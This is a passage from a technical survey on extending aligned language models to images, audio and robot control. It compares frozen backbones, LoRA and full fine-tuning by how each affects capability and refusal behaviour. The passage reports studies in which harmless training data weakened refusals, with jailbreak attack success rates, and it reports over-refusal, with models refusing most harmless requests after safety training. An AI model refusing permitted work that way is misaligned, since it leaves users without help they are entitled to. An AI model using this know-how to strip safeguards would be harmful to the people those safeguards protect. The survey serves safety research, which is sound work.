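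LLaVA-OneVision and NVLM-D are the most informative pair because both started from Qwen2-72B-Instruct and trained it. They ended 10.6 points apart. Both models' training data included text-only examples, so Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the text used for NVLM-D. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their image data, encoders and training schedules, and only a run of NVLM-D without the curated text could isolate its effect. Comparisons across the other rows are weaker because the backbones differ too.

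NVLM-D's average gain of 4.3 points does not show that unfreezing is better for text than freezing. Most of the gain comes from MATH, where its score rose from 59.7 to 73.1. Without MATH, the average gain is 1.3 points, and the MMLU score fell slightly, from 82.3 to 82.0. Dai and colleagues also used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to refine the answers in their text data, so NVLM-D was partly learning from a more capable model. The fair comparison would be a model whose backbone was given the same text training and then frozen before vision was added, but the table does not include one.

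More recent work suggests that training on images does little harm to text ability by itself. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, continued training on multimodal data left text scores within a point of a text-only control. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) held the amount of text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same for models from 71 million to 3 billion parameters. Those models learned text and images together from the start, so the result is little direct evidence about adding images in a later stage. Still, it makes it more likely that the older open models lost six or seven points because their later training contained too little good text.

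All of these figures measure skill, not refusal, and text data chosen to protect mathematics would protect refusals only if it included some.

### Where the trainable parts sit

NVLM's frozen runs used cross-attention because Dai and colleagues expected a frozen language model with only a projector to do badly. Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) had already measured this in *What matters when building vision-language models?*. While developing the 8-billion-parameter model Idefics2, they trained cross-attention and projector designs on the same data. They froze the image encoder and language model in one set of runs and put LoRA adapters on both in another. Their scores are averages over four tests, covering photographs, text in images, outside knowledge and captioning.

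| Design | Backbones frozen | LoRA on the backbones | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention layers | 66.7 | 67.3 | 0.6 |
| Image vectors in the input | 60.3 | 69.5 | 9.2 |

(The paper's text puts the larger gain at 12.9 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

Cross-attention scores more than six points higher than the input design when the backbones are frozen, but about two points lower when they can adapt. Laurençon and colleagues later reported that the cross-attention design had 2.5 billion new parameters spread through the depth of the language model, while the input design had 740 million, all in front of it. Adding only 200 million LoRA parameters across both backbones moved the input design from well behind to slightly ahead. The position of the trainable parameters mattered more here than their number. With the backbones frozen, the input design can change only what the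 language model receives, whereas cross-attention can correct the computation at many depths.

The adapters were on both the image encoder and the language model, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two produced the 9.2-point gain. Full unfreezing wasn't a workable alternative because it made training unstable, even at lower learning rates. The later paper also acknowledges that the comparison didn't include text-only benchmarks, so it's unknown how much text ability, if any, was lost.

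A developer who keeps the language model frozen therefore has a reason to prefer cross-attention, at least for models of this size. The penalty for using only a projector may shrink as the language model grows. GLM-5.2, a frozen model with 743 billion parameters, performed well with a projector, scoring 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, but that score alone doesn't show how much unfreezing would have added.

#### A frozen model that beat its trained counterpart

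Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *IAA*, went further and put whole transformer layers inside the frozen model. Their Inner-Adaptor Architecture starts from Llama3-8B and inserts a trainable layer after each of eight frozen ones:

X_out = φ_new(φ_frozen(X_in))

Each new layer starts as a copy of the frozen layer before it. The image path also has its own trainable word embeddings and output layer, while text-only conversations use only the original model.

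For comparison, Wang and colleagues used LLaVA-Llama3, which has the same language model and the same kind of image encoder. It was trained on the same 1.2 million examples, but its language model was not frozen.

| Test | LLaVA-Llama3 (trained) | Inner-Adaptor (frozen) |
|---|---|---|
| MME perception (images) | 1506.0 | 1560.2 |
| MMBench, English (images) | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| MMMU validation (images) | 36.8 | 39.0 |
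| MMLU (text) | 55.8 | 68.4 |
| HumanEval (text) | 38.4 | 59.2 |
| MATH (text) | 12.3 | 27.8 |

The frozen model does better in every row. For text, this comparison is cleaner than NVLM's because both models use the same backbone and data. It also shows how much an 8-billion-parameter model can lose when trained on a small, picture-heavy dataset with short answers.

The evidence on images is less complete. The tests cover perception and general knowledge, but the results include no scores on DocVQA or OCRBench, the kind of benchmark on which NVLM's frozen models lost most. The new layers also add capacity. Each is as large as an ordinary language-model layer, and adding eight increases the average time per answer on one benchmark from 0.103 to 0.124 seconds. Going from 14 to 22 new layers raised the English MMBench score from 74.9 to 76.0 but lowered the MME score from 1591.5 to 1531.7.

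Results depended a good deal on how the new layers were connected. A first version ran them as a parallel branch and added their output through a gate that started at zero. It scored 1425.4 on MME, compared with 1581.8 for the final design on the same enlarged dataset. A developer who gets poor results from one frozen design may therefore have learned little about freezing in general.

For text-only requests, the Inner-Adaptor model gives the same safety guarantee as Flamingo. A typed request with a picture passes through eight trained layers as well as the frozen ones, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the model still refuses harmful requests in that case.

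### Small models and narrow tasks

Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from embedding models, which convert each item into one vector so that a search system can find related items. In *Omni-Embed-Mini*, Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026) extended two such models to new kinds of input. They trained projectors and small adapters on the encoders, first with the backbone frozen and then with LoRA on the backbone as well.

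| Input | 0.9B frozen | 0.9B with backbone LoRA | 2.3B frozen | 2.3B with backbone LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.57 | 46.44 | 47.94 | 47.29 |
| Speech | 44.43 | 47.09 | 41.55 | 31.02 |
| Other audio | 33.72 | 34.83 | 33.97 | 25.57 |
| Images | 26.23 | 30.04 | 64.80 | 64.34 |
| Video | 18.80 | 24.46 | 55.18 | 54.60 |
| Visual documents | 46.98 | 51.04 | 58.10 | 58.02 |

In the smaller model, freezing the backbone gave scores one to six points lower than unfreezing it on every new kind of input, but three points higher on text. In the larger model, unfreezing lowered every score, especially for speech and audio, which the stage was meant to add. The larger model's backbone could already process images, which explains why unfreezing didn't help there, but not why speech scores fell. Kurpath and colleagues suggest that changes to the backbone disturbed the match between audio and text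 that the rest of the training was building.

These models are small and have no refusal behavior to lose. In a related set-up, three runs of the smaller model that differed only in random seed had standard deviations from 0.4 to 1.8 points, so the one-point gain on general audio may be noise. Still, the two halves of the table suggest that unfreezing doesn't always improve capability.

*EmbeddingGemma 2*, by contrast, observes that freezing a text-only backbone seems to limit how well it understands other inputs, and that many of the strongest multimodal embedding models train theirs. This pattern comes from systems that differ in many other ways, but it agrees with the results for the smaller Omni-Embed model, whose backbone had also been trained only on text.

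Freezing may reduce performance very little on a narrow task. *Visual Distortion Detection in UGC Images Using Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trained a model to find flaws such as blur in users' photographs. When the whole multimodal model was frozen and only a few query vectors and output layers were trainable, performance on familiar kinds of data did not fall significantly. The frozen model presumably already represented image quality well enough that the new parts only had to extract that information.

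### Robot control

A frozen backbone's features are much harder to use when the output is movement. Vision-language-action models usually produce motor commands through an added network called an action head, and the backbone does not learn how far to close a gripper from the captions or documents it was trained on.

*MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) froze one component of a robot model at a time to see which ones need to change during training. It used two small models, each with two image encoders: DINOv2, which is good at shape and depth, and SigLIP, which had learned to match images with text. The figures are success rates on the training tasks in two simulated benchmarks.

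| Frozen part | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% | 83% |
| Both image encoders | 20.0% | 92% |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5% | 89% |
| SigLIP only | 31.0% | 73% |
| All language layers | 0.0% | 29% |
| Early language layers only | 0.0% | 91% |
| Everything pretrained | 0.0% | 19% |

Freezing the language layers severely hurt performance on both benchmarks, though the SimplerEnv score fell to zero from only 13.5%. Freezing the image encoders generally helped, but freezing only SigLIP lowered the score on LIBERO-90. Freezing the early language layers reduced one model's score to zero and improved the other's, so a developer can't safely assume that such a finding from one robot model applies to another.

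*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) found something similar with a different set-up. With the vision-language model frozen and only an action head trained, success stayed between 0 and 2% on every benchmark. A more powerful head, which produces movements by diffusion, did better but remained limited. A fixed backbone evidently contains some information useful for action that a weak head can't extract.

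#### Models that learned to work with a frozen backbone

Those experiments started from vision-language models with little or no robot training. The result can be quite different when an action head has already learned from a large amount of robot data to use a backbone that doesn't change. Chand and Villa Floran (2026) compared two families of released models on LIBERO in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* NVIDIA kept the vision-language model in its GR00T models largely frozen during robot pretraining, while Physical Intelligence trained the one in its π models jointly with the action head. Chand and Villa Floran fine-tuned both families on new demonstrations, first with every weight trainable and then with the vision-language model frozen.

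On Spatial, a set of short tasks that vary the layout of objects, π0 and π0.5 each lost 23 points with the backbone frozen and ended at 74 to 75%. On Long, where each task chains several steps, π0 fell from 85% to 30% and π0.5 from 98% to 47%. Scores for GR00T N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7 changed by −6 to +1 points across the two sets, while N1, the first model in that family, lost 8 points on Spatial and 12 on Long. Frozen GR00T models also learned at least as fast as fully fine-tuned ones. N1.5 reached 80% on Spatial after 1,200 steps when frozen, compared with 2,000 with full fine-tuning.

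Chand and Villa Floran call their evidence for the pretraining explanation correlational. Their figures also fit at least one other explanation, that a larger action head may depend less on the backbone. With the backbone frozen, the π models had 578 and 693 million trainable parameters, while GR00T N1.5 to N1.7 had between 1.07 and 1.62 billion. The frozen π runs also lasted only six passes through the data, and π0 with full fine-tuning had needed eight to reach its best result on Long. Shorter training can't explain the drop in π0.5, however, which had passed 80% early with full fine-tuning. All of the tests were in simulation.

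If the pretraining explanation holds, freezing makes the most sense at the start of robot training. A developer who downloads a π model and freezes its backbone loses a lot of capability and gets less protection than it seems, because the backbone has already changed during robot pretraining. Freezing it afterward won't restore any refusals lost in that stage. A GR00T backbone should be closer to the original vision-language model.

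That choice also has a drawback. With full fine-tuning on all the data, the two families did about equally well on the short tasks, but π0.5 scored about eight points higher than GR00T on Long. With 25 demonstrations, π0.5 reached 63.5% on Long, more than any GR00T model reached with 100. Chand and Villa Floran treat this comparison between families as only indicative, because learning-rate schedules and much else differ.

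Some results fall between almost no loss of capability and collapse. *When to Switch* (2026) trained a robot model on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, with its vision-language model frozen and then with it trainable. Average success was 33.0% with the backbone frozen and 38.9% with it trainable. The gap was widest on tasks that depend on the backbone. Success was 21.0% against 31.0% on the track that varies the instructions, and 34.8% against 46.6% on unfamiliar textures. The paper's main experiments still kept the backbone frozen, because training it more than doubled every measure of resource use the paper listed. For a small team, that may be reason enough to freeze the backbone, whatever the effect on safety.

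#### Which layers to protect

The case for freezing a robot's image encoder is weaker than *MAPS* alone suggests. *VLM4VLA* (2026) froze the image encoders of three vision-language models during robot training, and their scores on one benchmark fell by 24, 21 and 42 points. Freezing the word embeddings instead made little difference. The paper's explanation is that the encoders had learned from ordinary pictures and had to adapt to robot scenes. The models in *MAPS* had a second encoder that captured depth well, which may be why they didn't need to adapt. Neither paper tests this directly.

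Huang and colleagues concluded from their own results that a hard freeze is too blunt, and replaced it with a pull towards the original weights. After a training step, their method moves a component part of the way back, provided the gradient indicates that moving back would also reduce the error. The strength of the pull depends on the component's position k among n, counted from the first image layers to the last language layers:

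λₖ = λ_max · (1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1))

The new method applies most strongly at the first image layers and not at all at the last language layer. On SimplerEnv, it raised one model's success rate from 13.5% to 30.0% on familiar tasks and from 8.9% to 35.8% on unfamiliar ones. Freezing DINOv2 had already given 30.5% and 33.6%, so most of the benefit did not require the new method. On a real robot arm, with ten trials per task, average success rose from 40.0% to 72.5% on familiar tasks and from 22.5% to 52.5% on unfamiliar ones.

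*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a similar compromise. It freezes the image encoder and the shallow language layers, trains the deeper ones, and mixes image captions into the robot data.

Both recipes protect perception and leave the deeper language layers free to learn movement. In the audio models that Foo and Lee examined, the tendency to refuse depended mainly on the middle and later layers of the language model. If robot models resemble them, the layers that must change for the robot to act are largely the ones that refusals depend on, so a developer can't protect refusals by freezing only the parts that can be frozen with little loss of capability.

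## Training all the weights: how new data overwrites aligned behaviour

Freezing the language model hurts performance most on documents and robot control, and a developer who can't accept that drop may unfreeze all of it. Full fine-tuning lets the optimiser change every weight that refusals depend on, and the training loss usually doesn't measure refusal, so refusals can weaken even if the new data contain nothing harmful.

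### What one training step does to refusals

Let L_new be the error on the new stage's data, which the optimiser reduces. Let L_safe be the error on a set of harmful requests paired with the refusals the model should give, which developers don't normally compute during such a stage. Their gradients are g_new and g_safe, and η is the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent moves the weights from θ to θ − η g_new. If the step is small, the safety error changes by

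ΔL_safe ≈ −η (g_safe · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step improves refusals as well as the new task. If it is negative, the gradients point in opposing directions and the safety error rises. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) describes A-GEM, a training method that allows only steps for which this product is not negative.

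If a model has two weights, with g_safe = (1, 2), g_new = (3, −2) and η = 0.1, a full step lowers the first weight by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.2.

| Weights trained | Change in safety error | Change in new task's error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1 | −1.3 |
| First only (second frozen) | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Second only (first frozen) | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Training both weights raises the safety error by 0.1, because the change in the second weight raises it more than the change in the first lowers it. If the second weight is frozen, training lowers the safety error by 0.3 and keeps about 70% of the progress on the new task. If the first is frozen instead, training raises the safety error by 0.4, four times as much as with neither frozen, and loses most of the progress. A developer who guesses which layers to freeze may freeze the ones whose updates would have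 helped.

The same sum applies to billions of weights. Most optimisers rescale each weight's step, so in practice we need the product of g_safe and the actual change in the weights. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the safety and task gradients during fine-tuning and finds that they conflict. Tracking their cosine similarity from step to step makes the conflict clearer.

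L_safe is an average, so it can hide individual failures. A training step might strengthen fifty refusals that were already firm and break one that was marginal, leaving the average unchanged. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore proposes limiting how often safety gets worse during fine-tuning, rather than limiting the mean safety loss.

#### Harm without an opposing gradient

After successful safety training, g_safe should be close to zero, because the optimiser has already reduced the safety error about as far as it can. The first-order formula then predicts almost no change, and the next term matters more:

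ΔL_safe ≈ −η (g_safe · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H g_new)

H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the safety error, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. At a minimum, moving the weights in any direction where the error curves upwards increases it. Refusals can therefore weaken even when the new data don't discourage them. Once the weights have left the minimum, g_safe is no longer zero, so the first term matters again.

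Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights. They presented this as a test of sensitivity, but it also separates the two effects. Random noise has an average dot product of zero with any gradient, so the average harm it does must come from curvature. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's refusals had disappeared, while its score for general helpfulness was falling only slowly. They also plotted both errors around the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found a narrower, steeper valley for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Evidently, a model's weights can change enough to remove its refusals while it still seems as capable as before.

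The loss of safety depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as how far they move. *AsFT*, which proposes a way to constrain fine-tuning, defines a direction as the difference in weights between an aligned and an unaligned model. Safety was preserved when the weights changed along that direction but degraded rapidly when they changed at right angles to it.

### An image stage with unsafe examples removed

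If harmless new data can weaken refusals, removing harmful examples should not be enough to keep refusals intact. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, an aligned language model. The study followed LLaVA-1.5's two-stage recipe, which unfreezes the whole language model in the second stage.

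Before training, they removed every example whose text was flagged by the safety classifier LLaMA-Guard-3 or whose picture was flagged by an explicit-image detector. They later used LLaMA-Guard-3 to judge the model's answers too, so the filtered data should have contained almost nothing that the tests would count as a harmful answer.

The table shows the results of this training and of several attempts to repair the damage. The last column is average accuracy on three tests of image understanding. All averages are reproduced as printed in the paper.

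| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat 7B before image training | 10.4% | Not applicable | 68.0% | Not applicable |
| After image training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| Safety training afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
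| Tulu-2 7B after image training | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
| Then preference training on text | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4% |
| Then preference training with images | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |

The average attack success rate on text rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. That average mostly reflects WildJailbreak, a benchmark of jailbreak resistance, where the rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. Refusals weakened less on SorryBench, the other text benchmark, where the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%.

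One improvement was that LLaMA-2 Chat refused fewer harmless requests after image training, with its refusal rate on those in XSTest falling from 68.0% to 19.6%. A general decline in the tendency to refuse would explain both this and the model's weaker refusal of harmful requests, but it can't fully explain what happened when Lee, Kim and colleagues repeated the training with the language model Vicuna. Attack success on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, while refusals on XSTest hardly changed, going from 27.3% to 25.3%.

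The 96.2% on images is harder to interpret because the original model couldn't take images, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The experiment doesn't show how much of this failure is forgetting and how much comes from refusals that never applied to images.

#### A loss that capability tests missed

LLaMA-2 Chat averaged 51.4% both before and after image training on seven text benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and multilingual ability. A developer who ran only those tests would have concluded that the image training had done no damage.

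Other image stages do harm some text skills, and an average score can hide this too. In *MLAN* (2024), Tu, Ni and colleagues started from a base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which had no instruction or safety training, and fine-tuned it on data with 6% text-only examples. Its average over eight text tests barely changed, from 58.8 to 58.7. But its score on CosmosQA, a test of reading and common sense, fell from 67.8 to 47.6, and its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, rose from 24.1 to 44.7. With 75% text-only examples, the CosmosQA score was 64.8. More text in the data helps with skills, but Tu and colleagues didn't test whether it helps with refusals.

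#### Where the model changed

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested safety every 400 steps over roughly 10,000 steps, and attack success on text rose as training went on. They also gave the original and adapted models the same harmful questions and compared the models' internal vectors layer by layer at steps 400, 5,200 and 10,000.

In the first few layers, the vectors stayed almost identical, with a cosine similarity near 1. Earlier work had identified layers 6 to 14 as "safety layers", which matter most for recognising and declining malicious requests. In these layers, the similarity fell gradually over training to about 0.5, and it was already relatively low at step 400. It fell further in the deeper layers.

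These measurements can't establish that changes in layers 6 to 14 caused the loss. A model that is about to answer a question will have different internal vectors from one that is about to refuse it, whichever weights are responsible. Changes in one layer also alter the inputs to every later layer. Freezing some of the layers during training is a better test.

### Freezing some of the layers

Lee, Kim and colleagues repeated the image training with different groups of LLaMA-2's 32 layers frozen.

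| Frozen layers | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | XSTest refusals | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 cut attack success on text by about 17 points, to 41.3%, without reducing image accuracy. This is the study's best evidence that changes to those layers contribute to the loss of safety. But 41.3% is still about four times the original model's 10.4%, so most of the loss occurred even with the supposed safety layers frozen. The same treatment helped Vicuna less, lowering attack success from 58.7% to 47.6%.

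Freezing either of the other two groups is rather like the bad choice in the two-weight case. Freezing layers 0 to 5 made text safety worse by 6.7 points, and freezing layers 15 to 31 lowered image accuracy by 16 points without improving safety. These differences are uncertain because the row with nothing frozen doesn't match the main experiment, where the same recipe gave 54.4% on text and 19.6% on XSTest, and the paper doesn't explain why. If two runs of one recipe can differ by four points, the 3-point rise from freezing the upper layers may be noise.

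These layer numbers may not apply to other models. Layers 6 to 14 are in the first half of LLaMA-2, but in the audio models that Foo and Lee studied, the tendency to refuse depended mainly on the middle and later layers.

The experiments leave out two useful comparisons, a fully frozen language model and one with LoRA adapters. On text-only input, a fully frozen model would have matched the original's 10.4% because its weights would be unchanged. Its attack success on images would have shown how much of the 96.2% comes from adding images alone. The recipe's first stage trains only the projector and so already produces such a model, which means the test would have needed no extra training. Freezing layers 6 to 14 reduced attack success on images only from 97.3% to 91.5%, which gives some reason to think that text refusals would have carried over poorly to images even in a fully frozen model.

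### Attempts at repair

Lee, Kim and colleagues tried two ways of adding VLGuard, a safety dataset of requests with images. One was to mix it into the image training, which cut attack success on images to 3.1% and barely reduced image accuracy, but attack success on text remained at 44.8%. On image benchmarks, the mixed model gave no harmful answers on FigStep, where the harmful request is written inside the picture, but it failed on 39.5% of SIUO, where the picture and the text can each be harmless on their own.

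Training on VLGuard after the image stage cut attack success to 0.7% on both text and images. Since the same safety data improved text refusals when it came last, the lack of text examples in VLGuard can't be the only reason that mixing failed. More likely, the much larger set of ordinary image instructions kept weakening the text refusals during mixed training while the safety examples were strengthening them.

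The final safety training raised refusals on XSTest to 73.2%, even higher than in the original model, and lowered average image accuracy by 22 points. Most of that drop came from one test, MME, on which accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. The other two scores fell by 5.2 and 2.8 points. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score far above 2%. The model could probably still interpret images much as before, but had begun refusing or stopped answering in the format the scoring program expected. In one reply consistent with this explanation, the model refused a question about terrorist recruitment from a text-only benchmark, then described "the image" as unsafe.

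For preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, Lee, Kim and colleagues used Tulu-2 7B. It has the same architecture as LLaMA-2 but hadn't already gone through this kind of training. Text-only pairs reduced attack success by about 24 points on text but by less than 5 on images. Pairs that included images lowered attack success to 19.5% on text and 14.0% on images, but raised refusals on XSTest from 14.4% to 42.0%.

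Their preferred solution was to average the weights of two trained models:

θ_merged = 0.4 θ_safe + 0.6 θ_chat

Here θ_safe is the model after final safety training, and θ_chat is a version of the image model with extra training on conversations about pictures. The merged LLaMA-2 model had attack success rates of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, with an image accuracy of 61.6%. For Vicuna, merging kept the attack success rate at about 1% and cut XSTest refusals to 31.1%, from 92.8% after final safety training, but image accuracy was 49.4%, nearly 12 points below the unrepaired model. A developer would need to check each merged model separately, because the good result for LLaMA-2 didn't fully carry over to Vicuna, a model of the same size.

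### Harmless text and the dispute over training settings

The problem also occurs without images. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studied custom fine-tuning of Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that ordinary, harmless datasets could degrade safety, though less than harmful ones did. A company could therefore remove its assistant's refusals by accident while teaching it something useful.

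Kim and colleagues later argued that much of this damage came from poor training settings. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on two common sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, starting from Qi and colleagues' settings and then varying the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per update) and the number of passes through the data. Smaller learning rates and larger batches generally preserved refusals better, and extra passes could make up for slower learning.

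On AdvBench, tuned settings cut attack success from 15.96% to 4.62% after training on Dolly and from 18.46% to 8.08% after training on Alpaca. The instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10 with Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 with Alpaca. Better settings can evidently remove a large part of the harm without making the model much less useful.

Some data did almost no harm. Attack success was 0.0% after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a dataset of instructions with explained answers, and 0.19% after training on 50,000. ORCA was slightly more similar to a safety dataset than Dolly or Alpaca were, but Kim and colleagues considered the similarity too low to explain the result. A developer therefore can't predict the damage from a dataset's size or from knowing that its content is harmless.

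The improvement from better settings looks smaller on harder tests. The table shows results after training on Dolly. The last two columns give the models' scores on harmless but complex prompts, and higher scores are better.

| Model | AdvBench, default | AdvBench, tuned | WildJailbreak, default | WildJailbreak, tuned | Harmless prompts, default | Harmless prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
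| Llama-2 7B | 15.96% | 4.62% | 57.50% | 48.85% | 80.48 | 74.76 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.46% | 13.27% | 83.10% | 66.70% | 88.57 | 80.00 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.04% | 18.27% | 79.95% | 65.65% | 82.86 | 77.62 |

With tuned settings, Llama-2 still gave harmful answers to nearly half of the WildJailbreak requests. The comparison has no scores from before fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly show how much of this behaviour fine-tuning caused. Lee, Kim and colleagues measured a harmful-answer rate of 10.9% for the same chat model before image training. They used a different judge and perhaps different questions, but the gap is so large that much of the safety loss from fine-tuning probably remained. All three tuned models also did worse on harmless prompts, so some of the safety gain may have come from refusing more often.

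Better settings may also fail to solve the problem when the new stage is demanding. Dolly and Alpaca mostly teach a model to follow instructions, which an aligned chat model can already do, so keeping updates small loses little performance. A model that must learn to read invoices or move a robot arm has to change more. Lee, Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002, the same as Kim and colleagues' default, and 64 examples per update, a fairly large batch for those experiments. Attack success on text still reached 54.4%.

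Kim and colleagues also proposed keeping a running average of the weights during training:

θ_avg,t = m θ_avg,t−1 + (1 − m) θ_t

Here m sets how much of the old average remains after each step. With m = 0.25, attack success on AdvBench fell to 2.70% after training on Dolly, and the instruction score was 4.33. The proposed explanation is that the average retains information from the original model. But if θ_avg starts at the original weights, they directly contribute only about 0.1% (0.25⁵) of the average after five steps. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain such a large gain, and developers should reproduce the result before relying on the method.

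Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite position in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, describing the trade-off as inevitable. In their theory of its limits, the outcome depends on how similar the datasets are, how much their contexts overlap and how the safety error changes near the aligned weights. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Better training settings can avoid weight changes that the new task doesn't need, such as jitter from small batches, but they can't help if learning the task itself requires changes that weaken refusals. The results for ORCA show that some tasks require little or no such change.

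### Whether the refusals are gone

There is evidence that training often leaves much of the old behaviour in the weights, although "overwriting" suggests that it is destroyed. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the loss landscape for harmful content (how the model's error on that content changes as its weights change) keeps its shape after fine-tuning, whichever method the developer uses. The paper infers that training moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights instead of erasing it.

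An experiment on a vision-language model supports this view more directly. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, changed the internal vectors of LLaVA-7B while it was answering, without changing its weights. The rate of unsafe answers to requests with images fell from 61.53% to as low as 3.15%. For the adjustment to restore refusals this well, the model must have kept at least some of what it needed to produce them.

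This also helps explain why repairs can be quick. For Lee, Kim and colleagues, image training took about six hours and final safety training about one hour. Until the repair is made, however, the model's ability to refuse doesn't protect users, because the model isn't using it.

### Evidence from newer models

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Llama-2, which is now old. Two later families, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3, had the same problem, with higher attack success than Llama-2 at the default settings. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, 2026) also reports that safety can degrade after training on harmless data, and tests a method for preventing this on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

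Safety training has also caused over-refusal in a newer vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites results from Rong and colleagues in which the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.0% to 95.0% after training on VLGuard, the dataset that Lee, Kim and colleagues used. Training on another safety dataset, Think-in-Safety, raised them to 64.0%. So a more capable backbone doesn't prevent this side effect, although the choice of data makes a large difference.

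The same paper shows that refusals can also fail to carry over to a new form of output. A model from the Qwen3-VL family refused 78.0% of one set of harmful requests when asked to answer a question about a picture, but only 9.7% when asked to mark something in the picture by its coordinates. Fine-tuning on safety examples raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%. The same failure could also occur in robot control, where the output is a movement and the model may never have learned what a refusal looks like.

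Safety training doesn't have to damage visual skill. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding et al., 2026) reports that safety training on examples that require reasoning about several images greatly reduced attack success and raised average accuracy on five general benchmarks by 0.83%. The collapse on MME therefore seems to come from the particular safety data and recipe.

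None of these studies repeats the whole experiment on a recent backbone, with filtered data and text refusals measured before and after full image training. The models whose size is stated have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The studies are good evidence that the problem persists in small open models, but a developer working with a much larger model will have to measure it there.

### When to train all the weights

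Full fine-tuning is the right choice when the new task needs changes throughout the model and the developer can restore and retest safety afterwards. Robot control is the clearest case. Full fine-tuning can also be justified for programming and mathematics, where low-rank LoRA fell well short of it. For documents and charts, a developer should first try training the image encoder while keeping the language model frozen, as Meta did.

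Full fine-tuning is less of a concern if the backbone hasn't yet had safety training, because the model has no learned refusals to lose. The developer can teach the new skill first and align the finished model once. The same is true if the developer has the original safety data and plans to repeat the whole alignment process. Full fine-tuning may also be acceptable for a closed system that only sorts invoices and never shows users free text, provided nobody later reuses the weights in a chatbot.

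Training all the weights is a poor choice for a small team that wants to add a modest skill to an assistant already in use and has no safety data of its own. Freezing the backbone or making a narrower update is a better starting point for such a team, although LoRA adapters can weaken refusals too. If the team does train every weight, it should start with a low learning rate and a large batch, save the original weights, and test the model on harmful and harmless requests every few hundred steps. In the LLaMA-2 experiment, internal changes were already visible at step 400, but the general text benchmarks showed no sign of a problem even at the end.

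## Training LoRA adapters on an aligned model

Developers often choose LoRA when a frozen backbone is too limiting and training every weight is too risky. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds an adapter BA, so the deployed model computes with W + BA. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but LoRA doesn't ensure that the model behaves as it did before while the adapter is active.

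### Recoverable weights and changed behaviour

A layer with two inputs and two outputs can show the difference. Suppose that the frozen matrix W passes both inputs through unchanged, and that a large second output leads the model to refuse. A developer trains a rank-1 adapter on harmless data and gets A = (1, 0) and B = (0, −1). The product BA then subtracts the first input from the second output.

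| Input | Output without the adapter | Output with the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Example of the new task (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Harmful request (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Another harmful request (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

For the first harmful request, the adapter halves the number that the refusal depends on, although the training data contained no harmful requests and W never changed. The second request is unaffected because its first input is zero. In general, an input x is unaffected only if Ax = 0, and an exact zero is very unlikely in a real model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model has seven kinds of matrix in each of its 32 layers, so a full set of adapters adapts 224 matrices, and a change in one layer alters the input to every later one. In practice, the adapted model computes something different on every input, including plain text. A projector attached to a frozen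 language model is safer in this respect, because text-only requests never pass through it.

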